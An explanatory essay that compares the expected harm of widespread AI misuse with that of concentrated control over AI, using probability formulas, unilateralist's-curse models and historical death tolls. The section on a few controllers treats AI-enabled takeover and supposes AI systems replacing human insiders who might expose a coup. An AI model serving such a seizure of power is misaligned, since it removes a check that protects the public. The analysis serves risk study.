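# Comparing the Expected Harm of Widespread AI Misuse and of Concentrated Control over AI

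## The two dangers and how expected harm is calculated

Many people can use powerful artificial intelligence (AI) to attack others, or a few people who control it can use it to seize and keep power. Measures against one of these dangers can worsen the other, so researchers, companies and governments have tried to weigh the two. They usually compare them by expected harm, which is the probability of each possible outcome times the harm it would cause, added up over all outcomes.

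Diffuse misuse is deliberate harm by any of the many people or groups with access to a dangerous AI capability. The standard example, from before modern AI, is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people and injuring hundreds. The cult also tried seriously to produce biological weapons but failed. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses such cases to argue that these attacks are rare because the same person seldom has both the skill and the desire to release a plague. He fears that AI will change this by guiding an ordinary person through the work step by step. He notes that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened but AI-led biological attacks have not.

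Concentrated abuse is the use of AI by the few who control it (a government, a company, a faction, one leader) to seize power or oppress others. The Chinese government has already used AI surveillance in its repression of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the west of the country. Autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei expects AI to remove that limit, which would raise the chance of entrenchment, where a seizure of power becomes almost impossible to reverse.

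People call both dangers "AI misuse". Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects to the shared name because it obscures the fact that the two dangers need different remedies. Against widespread misuse, a developer can train its models to refuse dangerous requests, or remove dangerous knowledge from the training data. These measures constrain users but do little against a chief executive who wants the model for a coup, or a government that takes the model over. For those cases, Shlegeris suggests transparency, so that a small group cannot conspire in secret, and security against insiders. Even these measures don't cover every case, since the person misusing the system may have full authority to use it. He worries that developers point to terrorists to justify their work on refusals and then take credit for reducing misuse in general.

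One reply is that refusals also help a little against concentrated control. An executive plotting a coup would find that the ordinary model refuses to help and would have to ask for a version without refusals, which the company can guard. This seems right for a coup inside a company, but the argument is much weaker for a government that extends its surveillance of dissidents through normal official channels.

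The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, is one example of the habit Shlegeris complains of. Its glossary defines malicious use as using something to cause harm on purpose, which would include harm caused by a dictator. But its chapters on malicious use cover criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, and seizure of power has no chapter of its own.

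This comparison excludes accidents and misaligned AI (systems that act against human intentions on their own), except where a source mixes them in, as some do deliberately. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), Richard Ngo argued that once AI systems act autonomously, a human who sends an AI system to do harm and a system that does harm without being told to will look alike except for the first step. He would instead sort threats by the size of the actor, since small actors are the danger when AI is decentralised and large ones are the danger when it is centralised.

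### Three things called concentration

"Concentrated" is ambiguous. *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates three questions: who develops the leading models, who provides them as a service, and who directs what they do. AI can be concentrated in one of these ways but not the others. For example, three companies might build every leading model and license them to hundreds of hosts, whose customers set the tasks. The essay argues that development is becoming concentrated, that provision is consolidating, and that control remains fairly diffuse because so many users choose what the systems work on.

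Concentrated abuse depends on the third sense. The other two still matter, because a developer or provider that can cut users off, or change what the model will do for them, has some control it can use later. Surveys do not always use this narrow meaning. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes the unfair distribution of benefits and growing inequality in its category for power centralisation. An expert may therefore rate that category as severe because of concerns about wages or house prices.

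### Why one danger bears on the other

Restricting access to a capable model keeps it from some attackers but also strengthens those who still have access. The clearest recent example began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws, only to a fixed set of companies so that they could repair their own systems. In June it released Fable 5, a version with safeguards. Days later the White House barred all foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic withdrew them for a time because it could not easily comply. *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that each restriction moved decisions about access towards a few companies and agencies. *open platforms beat power plays*, a letter published that same month by the education company DeepLearning.AI, similarly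 argues that both the government and Anthropic had shown they could cut off others' access.

The Stimson piece also cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, trail the leading closed ones by six to nine months. If that is right, withholding a model delays diffuse misuse by less than a year, and prevents further harm only if defenders use the time well. Stimson's preferred remedy, faster patching and sturdier infrastructure, would reduce the harm from attacks without restricting access. The trade-off between the two dangers therefore applies to access rules but not to every safety measure. The piece also accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

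Spreading AI more widely is the reverse case. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, examined methods that let scattered groups train a model together over ordinary connections. They found that such training could spread dangerous capabilities and make projects harder to detect or shut down, but might also reduce harmful concentration of power. Some safety proposals openly accept the opposite trade-off. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a joint project of the United States, its allies and private firms, and concedes that this could reduce the number of leading projects in the world from perhaps four to perhaps one. To limit the resulting concentration of power, it calls for oversight by Congress and the courts.

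Whether publishing AI models is advisable can depend on who the likely attackers are. Ngo gives the example of biological weapons. Open models look dangerous if the main fear is terrorists, but states have built most of the worst biological weapons, and they will have AI whether or not anyone publishes it. If states are the main threat, open models might mainly help defenders. Concentrated control over AI does not prove that a catastrophe will follow, either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that anyone who predicts one should explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

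### The formula

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define AI risk as the expected size of the harm over a stated period. For a list of separate outcomes,

expected harm = Σ p(ω) × L(ω)

where ω stands for one possible outcome, p(ω) for its probability, L(ω) for the loss it would cause, and Σ for the sum over all outcomes. Multiplication is a choice. The European Union's AI Act defines risk only as a "combination" of probability and severity, and Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, show that different readings of that word lead to different results. They read the Act as putting severity first.

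To compare the two dangers it helps to break probability and loss into parts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The second and third can be merged into one chance per actor per year. Damage can be split into severity for each year the harm lasts, and duration, which matters little for a bomb and a great deal for a dictatorship. That gives

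expected harm from one year's events = N × p × S × D

with N the number of capable actors (those able to cause the harm if they chose to), p the yearly chance that any one of them does so, S the severity per year and D the duration in years. Invented numbers show how it works:

| | Diffuse misuse | Concentrated abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Capable actors (N) | 1,000 | 5 |
| Chance per actor per year (p) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
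| Severity per year (S) | 1 million deaths | 100 million people oppressed |
| Duration (D) | 1 year | 20 years |
| Expected harm | 10,000 deaths | 10 million person-years of oppression |

Expected harm depends mainly on the number of actors in the left-hand column and on severity and duration in the right-hand column. Doubling the dictatorship's duration to 40 years doubles its expected harm without changing its probability. Multiplying N by p is an approximation that works while the product is small. Formal models describe more exactly how risk grows with the number of actors.

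There is more evidence about the factors for misuse than for concentrated control. The method of Murray and colleagues aims to cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and has been applied most fully to cyberattacks. It does not include seizure of power by those who own the AI.

### Probability per year and over a period

In the example, the yearly chance of a mass attack is about 1,000 × 1/100,000, or 1%. Over a longer period that adds up. If the yearly chance p stays the same and the years are independent, the chance of at least one event in n years is

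1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A risk of 1% a year over 30 years gives a cumulative risk of 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. The hypothetical takeover risk of 0.5% a year gives about 14% over the same period. A forecast of 26% by mid-century may therefore be equivalent to a forecast of 1% a year, so comparing one source's yearly figure directly with another's thirty-year figure is badly misleading. The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful for AI, because capabilities change from month to month. If the rate changes, the cumulative risk is one minus the product of each year's probability of avoiding the event.

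Attacks can recur, so the calculation uses their expected number over 30 years, which is 0.30, slightly more than the 26% chance of at least one. A fully entrenched world government could arise only once, so its expected harm is calculated from the chance that it arises at all.

The choice of period also affects the comparison. If an analyst counts only harm that falls within ten years, the total leaves out nearly all the harm from a century-long dictatorship but includes almost all the harm from a plague. Counting all the harm from events that begin within ten years avoids this, but the analyst then has to estimate how long a regime would last. The analyst also has to define the event, since "an AI-enabled coup" might or might not include failed attempts, or a sitting president who cancels elections.

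### Total and marginal risk

Total risk is all the expected harm from a given source. Marginal risk is the part that a technology or policy adds. Terrorists and coups both existed before AI, so only marginal risk measures what AI contributes. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimate the yearly damage from an attack type, first with little or no AI and then with AI. They multiply four factors, so if AI raised each by half, expected damage would be about five times the baseline.

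Estimates of how much risk a new model adds depend on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world without modern AI with one that already contains the riskiest models on the market. Against the second baseline, each new model can look safe while the total risk rises to an unacceptable level. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* documents that some companies' safety policies let them weaken their own protections if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. The essay *marginal risk is bs* objects that small increases add up. If ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, they add about 10% between them, and compounding at that rate would more than triple the risk in a year.

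Whether to restrict access to an AI model depends on how much the restriction would change each danger, rather than on which danger is larger overall. A restriction lowers expected harm if it prevents more harm from widespread misuse than it adds from concentrated abuse. This could be true even if concentrated abuse were the larger danger in total, provided the restriction barely affected it.

### Deaths and lost freedom

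The bottom row of the table compares 10,000 deaths with 10 million person-years of oppression. The formula can't determine which is worse, and there is no agreed way to convert one into the other. Murray and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring cyberattacks in dollars, but European regulators can't avoid it because the AI Act covers harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. Some legal scholars hold that quantifying a right is a contradiction in terms. Gasiola and colleagues think careful balancing can reconcile rights with quantification, but they warn of "risk hacking" if companies may choose the method themselves.

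One way to compare the two harms is to convert them into death-equivalents, a unit that puts deaths and other losses on one scale. Suppose that a death takes away 50 years of life, and that a year under oppression loses a tenth of its value. Then 500 person-years of oppression equal one death, and the concentrated abuse in the example comes to 20,000 death-equivalents, twice the harm of the diffuse misuse. If the year loses only a hundredth of its value, the figure falls to 2,000, a fifth of the harm of the diffuse misuse. Neither assumption is absurd, but people can at least argue directly about the break-even severity, the loss per year of oppression at which the two harms are equal. Each danger can also lead to the other kind of harm. Dictatorships kill people, and Amodei warns that an overreaction to AI-driven terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state.

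## Formal models of how risk grows with the number of capable actors

Some arguments about diffuse misuse concern so many people that N × p no longer approximates the probability of an attack. The exact expression takes two steps. An actor who causes a catastrophe with probability p in a given year avoids causing one with probability 1 − p. If n actors behave independently of each other, the probability that none of them causes one is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one does is

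1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This has the same form as the cumulative risk over n years, with actors in place of years. For n actors over t years, the exponent is n × t. If each actor has a chance of one in a million per year, the results are:

| Capable actors | Expected events per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.99% |

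The chance of at least one attack in a given year grows almost in proportion to the number of capable actors up to about 100,000, and then levels off. With a million actors, the average is one attack a year, but 37% of years have no attack and 26% have two or more. If attacks can recur, expected harm keeps growing after this probability levels off. A rule that cut the number of capable actors from ten million to five million would halve the expected number of attacks, but the chance of at least one each year would still exceed 99%.

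The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration. Researchers would need risk models and trials to estimate how many people could actually make a dangerous pathogen.

### Well-meaning actors

People can also cause a disaster by mistake. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider groups whose members all want the common good and can each take some drastic step alone. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV and have to decide whether to publish. Most think publication is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

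In the model, an act has a true value V*, positive or negative, that nobody knows. Each of N agents estimates V* with a random error that averages zero and is independent of the other agents' errors. Any agent whose estimate is positive goes ahead. One agent is enough to carry out the act, so it happens whenever the most optimistic agent's estimate is positive, however pessimistic the others are.

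Suppose the act is harmful, with V* = −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An agent then mistakes the act for a good one when the error exceeds +1, which happens 15.9% of the time. The chance that at least one of N agents makes this mistake is 1 − 0.841ᴺ, which is 58% for five agents. Bostrom and colleagues say it passes 50% at four agents, though the exact figure is 49.9%. In another of their examples, any of twenty countries could cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. For twenty agents, the chance is 97%.

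In the unilateralist's curse, the probability that at least one of n agents acts is again 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is each agent's chance of honestly mistaking a harmful act for a good one. The name comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, in an earlier version by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), proves that this probability approaches 1 as the number of agents grows, unless the largest possible error is too small to make the act look good.

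The worse the act, the more slowly the probability that someone goes ahead approaches 1 as the number of agents grows. With V* = −3, it takes about 500 agents to reach an even chance, and with V* = −5 it takes about 2.4 million. The curse is therefore mainly a problem for acts whose harm is hard to see. One historical example is Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859, expecting little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Assuming that errors follow a bell curve may understate the risk, though, since people sometimes make much larger errors than it predicts.

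Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who act for the common good in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, until the group is no longer biased towards acting. They can pool their information if they can talk. Otherwise, each can estimate the act's value assuming that everyone else has decided against it, and require a higher estimate before going ahead. In a version of the model where good and bad acts are equally common, the best threshold for the estimated value is zero for a single agent, 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. Agents can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide. In the five-agent example, a majority vote would approve the harmful act about 3% of the time.

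The principle can discourage worthwhile whistleblowing. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. An imaginary vote among them would have gone against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have supported the leak. That answers the objection in this case, but it makes the result depend heavily on who gets a vote.

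In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Stuart Armstrong accepts the argument but questions how often it matters, because institutions already deal with many such cases. Even if a single city could afford to cool the planet, it would be unlikely to do so over the world's objections, because countries settle such matters in long negotiations. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on to the later stages of testing, which exist to catch dangerous drugs. Entrepreneurs should often pursue ideas that most people consider worthless, because a market economy depends on such attempts even though most fail.

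Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for very rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and he places future AI in all three groups. His examples suggest that the risk depends on the number of safeguards between one person's decision and the harm, as well as on n and p.

The forum essay *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* makes a different objection, that the result depends on agents following their own impressions without considering what they could infer from the others' inaction. Suppose 15 researchers each have a 75% chance of judging correctly whether a paper is safe to publish. If each follows their own judgement, a harmful paper will be published 99% of the time. But a rational researcher would notice that their decision only matters if the other 14 have all held back, which suggests that the paper is dangerous. However, if everyone reasoned this way and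 never published, the others' inaction would carry no information.

Researchers can reduce this risk by publishing only some of the time when their impression is favourable, in this case with a probability of about 15%. The chance that a harmful paper appears then falls from 99% to about 43%, and it hardly changes as more researchers join. A majority vote, however, would go wrong less than 2% of the time.

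### Experiments on the curse

In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested how people actually behave, using eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to hypothetical scenarios, and members of the public played games for money. In each case, everyone who could impose an event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it.

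Participants often imposed an event that looked only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might know more. They also sometimes held back from an event that looked desirable because they didn't want sole responsibility for a bad outcome. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people imposed events too often. Fear of responsibility reduced this excess when only a few people could impose the event and they knew the stakes were high. Lower confidence may partly explain this fear. The experiments in *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* showed that people feel less confident when they decide for others, even if they perform just as well.

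One of the games, which Kunal Baldava rebuilt as a computer simulation called *Unilateralist*, shows why players in larger groups need stronger evidence before acting alone. A prize is in box A or box B with equal probability. The group opens A unless at least one player insists on B, and each player receives a private hint that is between 51% and 100% reliable. With three players, the best rule is to insist on B only if a hint pointing to it is at least about 75% reliable, and with a hundred players this threshold rises to about 98%.

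In Baldava's rough approximation of the human data, people's average threshold rises only from about 76% to 78% as the group grows. If a hundred players all used a threshold of 78%, they would open the wrong box almost every time the prize was in A. With the best threshold, they would do so about 4% of the time.

These experiments give some reason to expect that a few well-meaning people in control of a dangerous AI system would be more careful than a thousand would be. But all the participants shared a goal, so the results don't show how people who want to harm others would behave.

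### Why malicious actors need a different model

In the unilateralist's curse, the harm comes from a mistake, so sharing information or holding a vote can prevent it. A terrorist who wants to kill thousands of people has made no such mistake, and better information may make the attack more effective. The model's reassuring result about very bad acts also fails when people intend harm. Few well-meaning people would wrongly conclude that releasing a plague was beneficial, but a cult that wants mass death may prefer the worst weapon it can get. An extortionist falls between the well-meaning person and the cult because, as Bostrom and colleagues note, self-interest can conflict with the common good, and then someone may cause harm without misjudging anything.

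For malicious actors, p is easier to understand as a product of three probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one capable person in 10,000 wants to carry out a mass attack, one in ten of those tries in a given year, and one attempt in ten succeeds. Then p is one in a million. Restricting access reduces the number of capable actors, policing reduces the number of attempts, and better defences reduce the share that succeed.

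Both models can apply to the same technology. Lewis and colleagues give the example of researchers who synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published its genome, although others might have held back for fear of misuse. Similarly, a company that releases an open-weight AI model may mean well but be more optimistic than its competitors. The more companies are able to release such a model, the more likely it is that one of them will. Once it is released, more malicious people can use it.

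### Models of how long a civilisation survives

Cooper and Sotos applied this kind of reasoning to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see so little evidence of alien civilisations if Earth is not special. Cooper's *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) argues that any species able to travel into space will soon use its computers to engineer its own biology, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone.

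If each pathogen killed only half the population, civilisation would end much more slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten billion people each have a one in ten million chance per year of releasing such a pathogen. Attacks would start at about 1,000 a year, and within about a year ten halvings would leave roughly ten million people. But potential attackers die along with everyone else, so attacks become rarer. After twenty halvings, fewer than 10,000 people are left, and the expected rate is about one attack per thousand years. Reaching 23 halvings, when about 1,200 people are left, takes about 8,400 years on average. For most of that time only a few thousand people are alive, so a civilisation's average lifespan can be a poor guide to how long a society of billions would last.

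Sotos published a mathematical model in 2017. It has two parameters: the number of actors able to end their civilisation, and the chance per year that each does so. Both stay constant. The chance of surviving t years is then (1 − p) raised to the power n × t, and the average lifespan is

L = 1 / (−n × ln(1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. Since −ln(1 − p) is always slightly larger than p, the lifespan L must be less than 1/(n × p). A thousand actors with a yearly chance of one in a million each would give a civilisation less than 1,000 years on average, and a million such actors would give it less than one year.

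Sotos used data from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to inform the parameter for biotechnology. The model gave a median survival time for civilisations of decades to centuries, even with optimistic assumptions about psychology and society. Half of the remaining civilisations would be lost in each median survival time, so after 80 of these periods only about one in 10²⁴ would be left, which would be enough to explain why we see no others.

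The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are very uncertain. Many people who publish biomedical research couldn't end civilisation if they tried, and nobody has measured how likely a capable biologist is to want to. A tenfold error in either parameter changes the predicted lifespan tenfold.

### Testing the assumptions

The formula assumes that the actors are independent. In practice, the same obstacle might stop all of them, or the same discovery might help all of them. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a type of weapon can't work at all, and a 10% chance that it works and each actor has a one in 100,000 chance of using it successfully each year. The average probability per actor is still one in a million. But with a million actors, the chance of at least one attack in a year is 10% instead of 63%, because the weapon probably can't work for anyone.

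The expected number of attacks is still one a year, since there would be about ten a year if the weapon worked. Correlation therefore makes both years without attacks and clusters of attacks more likely. If ten simultaneous epidemics would do more than ten times the damage of one, for instance because hospitals could not cope, expected harm rises even though the probability of at least one attack falls. With only 1,000 actors, correlation makes almost no difference to that probability.

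The assumption that everyone has the same p matters less for the total risk, which depends almost entirely on the sum of the individual probabilities. A million people with a chance of one in a million each pose about the same risk as 1,000 people with a chance of one in 1,000 each among 999,000 harmless ones. But how the risk is distributed matters a great deal for policy. In the second case, keeping the technology from those 1,000 people would remove the whole risk, while halving access at random would remove only half the expected attacks. The added risk from wider access also depends on who gains it next. If the most determined attackers can already build a weapon without AI, the next million users may add little.

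In *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe in the World with Exponentially Growing Technologies*, Shovelain and Turchin (2018) criticise Sotos for holding the number of actors constant. As technologies become cheaper, more people can afford them. If 100 actors each have a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the cumulative risk reaches 10% after about 100 years and 95% after about 3,000. If the number of actors instead doubles every two years, the risk reaches 10% after about 10 years and 95% after about 20. If each actor's chance were ten times lower, the risk would reach these levels less than seven years later.

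Shovelain and Turchin conclude that most of the risk would fall within a single "dangerous decade", which could begin as early as the 2020s. Their paper is a rough draft with some equations unfinished, but exponential growth does have this effect on the formula. It is much less clear that the number of capable actors doubles every two years. They infer this mainly from the falling price of computing and DNA sequencing, but cheap equipment alone does not make someone able to build a weapon.

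These calculations leave out any learning from attacks or improvement in defences. If the number of actors doubles every two years, the risk per actor has to halve over the same period to keep the total risk steady. That is demanding, but Armstrong's examples show that societies adapt when they have time. Shovelain and Turchin add that smaller disasters are likely to come before larger ones, and that one of them might halt technological progress before a larger one became possible. They warn that this protection could fail if the number of actors grew so quickly that many smaller disasters struck at once.

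One proposed solution is a worldwide control system that would license a limited number of actors to use dangerous technology. This would reduce n, the number of actors capable of misuse, but would give enormous power to whoever ran the system. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" raises a similar question about technologies that could destroy a civilisation unlucky enough to develop them.

### A few controllers

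The same formula applies to concentrated abuse, with a small n and a larger p, so a small number of actors does not guarantee a low probability. Five controllers who each have a 1% chance of seizing power in a given year create a yearly risk of 4.9%. That is about the same as the risk from 50,000 people with a one-in-a-million chance each, although the harm per event may be very different.

By this formula, every additional controller raises the risk. That is right only if the others can't stop a takeover. In the opposite case, where a takeover needs the cooperation of all five and they decide independently, the chance is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. Real cases are probably between these extremes, and a small extension of the formula covers them. Let a be the yearly chance that a controller attempts a takeover that would succeed if nobody resisted, and b the chance that any given rival stops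 it. For small values of a, the yearly risk from n controllers is approximately

n × a × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻¹

The first factor counts the people who might seize power, and the last is the chance that an attempt gets past all the others. With a set at 1%, the yearly risk is:

| Controllers | Rivals can't stop it (b = 0) | Each rival has a 20% chance | Each rival has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
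| 2 | 2% | 1.6% | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.3% | 0.02% |

Adding a controller to a group of n lowers the risk if b, the chance that one controller stops another, is greater than 1/(n + 1). A second controller lowers the risk only if b is above 50%, while a sixth does so if b is above about 17%. If b is between 0 and 50%, the risk rises at first and then falls as controllers are added, so moving from one controller to three could raise the risk even if moving from one to ten would lower it.

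This matters for the proposed joint project of the United States and its allies, which might reduce the number of leading AI projects from four to one. Under these assumptions, the merger reduces the risk of a takeover if each of the four projects has less than a 37% chance of stopping a takeover by another, and increases it if the chance is higher.

These results again depend on independence. Four companies in one country may all obey the same government, in which case they add much less protection than the formula suggests. Controllers can also collude. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas give the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by withdrawing. Society is better off if each boss is ready to leave without consulting the others, so a principle that encourages conformity could help the cartel survive. Rivalry might also raise the value of a, if controllers try to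 seize power because they fear that someone else will do it first.

An actor that can halt a system but can't direct it, such as a court, adds to the protection without adding another possible usurper. But people with a veto also block good decisions. Bostrom and colleagues show that this is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, citing the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If a measure has a true value of +1 and five well-meaning members judge it with the same errors as before, there is a 58% chance that at least one vetoes it.

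Insiders such as Ellsberg are another check, and here risk falls as more people are involved. If a coup needs 100 people and each has a 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If AI systems replace 95 of them and never expose anything, the chance falls to 10%.

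## The historical record of killing by states and by non-state groups

A common argument for treating concentrated power as the greater danger is that governments killed far more people in the twentieth century than terrorists did. The size of the difference depends on which deaths count as killing by a government, and plausible estimates vary by a factor of about fifteen.

### Democide

The political scientist R. J. Rummel coined the word "democide" for murder by government. His definition, which the genocide scholar Barbara Harff sets out in an assessment of his work, covers the intentional killing of unarmed people by government agents acting under official policy or orders. Rummel included prisoners who died in labour camps because the authorities did not care whether they lived, and people who died in famines that a government caused or knowingly allowed. He also included people killed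 by rebels and warlords who governed territory. He left out soldiers who died in battle, people executed for capital crimes, and civilians who died in attacks on military targets.

For years Rummel put the total for 1900–1999 at 174 million. He later raised it by half, and his web page *20th Century Democide* gives the sum:

174 million + 38 million (famine under Mao Zedong, 1958–62) + 50 million (colonial rule) = 262 million

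He had previously counted none of the deaths in the Chinese famine, but added them after concluding that they were an intentional consequence of government policy. His earlier figure for deaths under colonial rule was only 870,000. The two additions make up a third of the new total, and anyone who thinks Mao's government was incompetent rather than murderous can reasonably exclude the famine deaths.

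Harff complained in 1996 that Rummel almost always chose numbers skewed towards the highest guesses. She has since become more sympathetic, because few killers keep accurate records and Rummel collected many estimates for each event. His ranges were very wide. For Communist China, before he added the famine, he put the death toll between 6 million and 103 million, with 35 million as the most likely figure.

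A more damaging criticism is about how Rummel chose a figure within such a range. He assumed that overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out. Dulić (2004), in *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, checked this for communist Yugoslavia and found that many of the estimates came from hearsay and highly biased authors. Demographic research showed that Rummel's middle figures were much too high. This can happen because an underestimate can't go below zero, while an overestimate has no upper limit. For example, if 100,000 people died and the estimates range from 50,000 to a million, the midpoint is 525,000, more than five times the true number. Dulić examined only one country, and the problem would affect the world total only if Rummel relied on similar sources elsewhere.

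Other scholars reach lower numbers mainly because they count fewer kinds of death. Harff counts about 5.5 million victims of genocide in the Holocaust, meaning Jews, Roma and others whom the Nazis killed for their group identity. Rummel attributed 20.9 million deaths to Nazi Germany, a total that also includes prisoners of war and other civilians. For Cambodia, he counted 3.2 million victims of democide between 1967 and 1987. Harff first used estimates of 1.9 to 3 million for the four years of Khmer Rouge rule, but lowered her figure after reading a CIA demographic study that suggested 1.2 to 1.3 million.

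Schneider and Bussmann, in *Accounting for the dynamics of one-sided violence*, cite a comparison of Rummel's and Harff's yearly figures for the period after the Second World War, in which Rummel's are often two to ten times higher. Harff's data cover only genocide and "politicide", the killing of people for their political or social affiliation, and both require intent. If the same gap held for the whole century, Rummel's original 174 million would fall to between 17 and 87 million.

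That is a crude extrapolation, and 17 million is almost certainly too low for all intentional killing by states, though it is useful as a lower bound. The Holocaust and the genocides in Cambodia and Rwanda killed more than 7 million people even by narrow counts, which would leave fewer than 10 million for Stalin, Mao and everyone else.

### Terrorism and Aum Shinrikyo

The usual source for non-state attacks is the Global Terrorism Database, which the START consortium maintains at the University of Maryland. It lists more than 200,000 attacks since 1970 and, according to Our World in Data's *Number of terrorist attacks*, excludes terrorism by states. The data company Knoema puts deaths from 1970 to 2014 at more than 310,000. According to START's *Global Terrorism Overview* (2020), annual deaths peaked at over 44,000 in 2014 and fell to 20,300 in 2019. If deaths fell every year in between,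 terrorism killed between 410,000 and 510,000 people in the fifty years to 2019. These figures include the attackers, who made up about a quarter of the dead in 2019.

The attacks of September 11, 2001, killed nearly 3,000 people. This was more than any other terrorist attack, but less than 1% of the fifty-year total. Most of the deaths in that total came from thousands of smaller attacks, many of them in civil wars.

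Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway, is the best-known case of a private group that tried to kill on a huge scale with unconventional weapons. Its sarin killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 14 in Tokyo the next year. *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020* lists 5,500 injuries from the Tokyo attack, though that number seems to include many people who went to hospital with mild symptoms or none. The cult also tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, but caused no known deaths that way. The deadliest event in the same study is the 2009 violence in the Chinese city of Urumqi, which killed 184 people without any chemical weapon.

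Attacks on nuclear sites have a similar history. *50 Years of Terrorism against the Nuclear Industry* lists 91 incidents, which killed 19 people in total.

### Both kinds of killer in one dataset

Rummel's figures and the terrorism database cover different years and follow different rules, but the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) applies one definition to both states and non-state groups. *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) defines one-sided violence as the use of armed force against civilians by a government or formally organised group that kills at least 25 civilians in a year. The definition excludes deaths from famine and extrajudicial killings in state custody. Read literally, the second exclusion would cover murders in a death camp. UCDP therefore undercounts killings by states in particular.

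Our World in Data's *Millions have died in conflicts since the Cold War* (2024) puts the UCDP total at about 1.3 million deaths from one-sided violence between 1989 and 2025. It does not separate killings by states from those by other groups, but other sources allow a rough split. *Trends in One-sided Violence by Non-state Actors* (Eck and Hultman, 2016) found that non-state groups killed an average of 6,598 civilians a year from 1989 to 2014, or about 172,000 in total. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026) attributes almost 5,900 of the 76,500 deaths in 2025 to governments, which leaves about 70,000 for non-state groups. If non-state groups killed at their 1989–2014 average rate from 2015 to 2024, they have killed about 300,000 civilians since 1989, and governments about a million.

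*Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts* (Chae, 2025) uses the same programme's data but reports a smaller gap, with states killing 977,000 civilians and rebels killing 529,000. These figures are only a rough guide, because they add up to more than Our World in Data's total, and because Chae dates them from 1946 to 2022 although the programme's data on one-sided violence begin in 1989. In both sources, governments killed about two or three times as many civilians as non-state groups did.

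This result depends on Rwanda, where about 800,000 of the conflict deaths since 1989 occurred, most of them in the government-sponsored genocide of 1994. Excluding Rwanda, non-state groups killed more civilians than governments did. The shares also change sharply from year to year. Governments committed less than a fifth of one-sided killings in 2019, about two-fifths in 2020, and 8% in 2025. Pettersson, Davies and colleagues found in *Organized violence 1989–2020* that Ethiopian and Eritrean troops massacred civilians in Tigray in 2020.

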